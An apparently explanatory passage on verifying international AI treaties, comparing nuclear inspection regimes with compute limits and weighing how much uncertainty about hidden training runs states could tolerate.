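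Nuclear treaties have tolerated some doubt. Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's main task as the timely detection of significant quantities of missing nuclear material, a lower standard than accounting for every gram. They also contrast the very intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, with the remote sensors of the nuclear test ban. Wan, Miars and colleagues try to measure such differences in intensity in *Trust but Quantify* (2026) so that negotiators of AI treaties can learn from them.

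An AI treaty has no significant quantity as well founded as the nuclear one. Physicists can calculate roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous. It therefore chose a low limit, which makes every gap in observation and every lost record more serious.

Daley worries that more certainty about compliance requires states to reveal more. Access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Better AI tools would make this worse, because software that is good at finding violations in a data centre's records may also be good at inferring secrets from them. If states withhold information, opponents of the treaty can use the remaining doubt to demand even more access.

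Daley gives the example of a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance, to avoid surprising each other, but could train as much as they liked. A missed run would do less harm than under a ban, so the two governments could accept more doubt about whether every run had been declared. Daley concedes that a country that expects its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

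Much of this dispute depends on what a state could do with one hidden run. A few undeclared warheads would rarely change the balance between countries that already have thousands, which is partly why nuclear treaties could work despite some uncertainty. Other states could probably also tolerate a hidden model that put its owner only a few months ahead, but they might never catch up if it could quickly design better models. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that secret projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI was already greatly accelerating its own development.

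Even someone who takes the strict view has to compare an imperfect treaty with no treaty. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 10% without a treaty and 2% with one, the treaty would lower the ten-year risk from 65% to 18%. But it could do harm if it persuaded a cautious state to stop while a cheater carried on.

Better verification tools could make the choice easier. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and policy changes in the next few years could reduce the cost of checking future agreements and the security concerns it raises. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with the security concerns.
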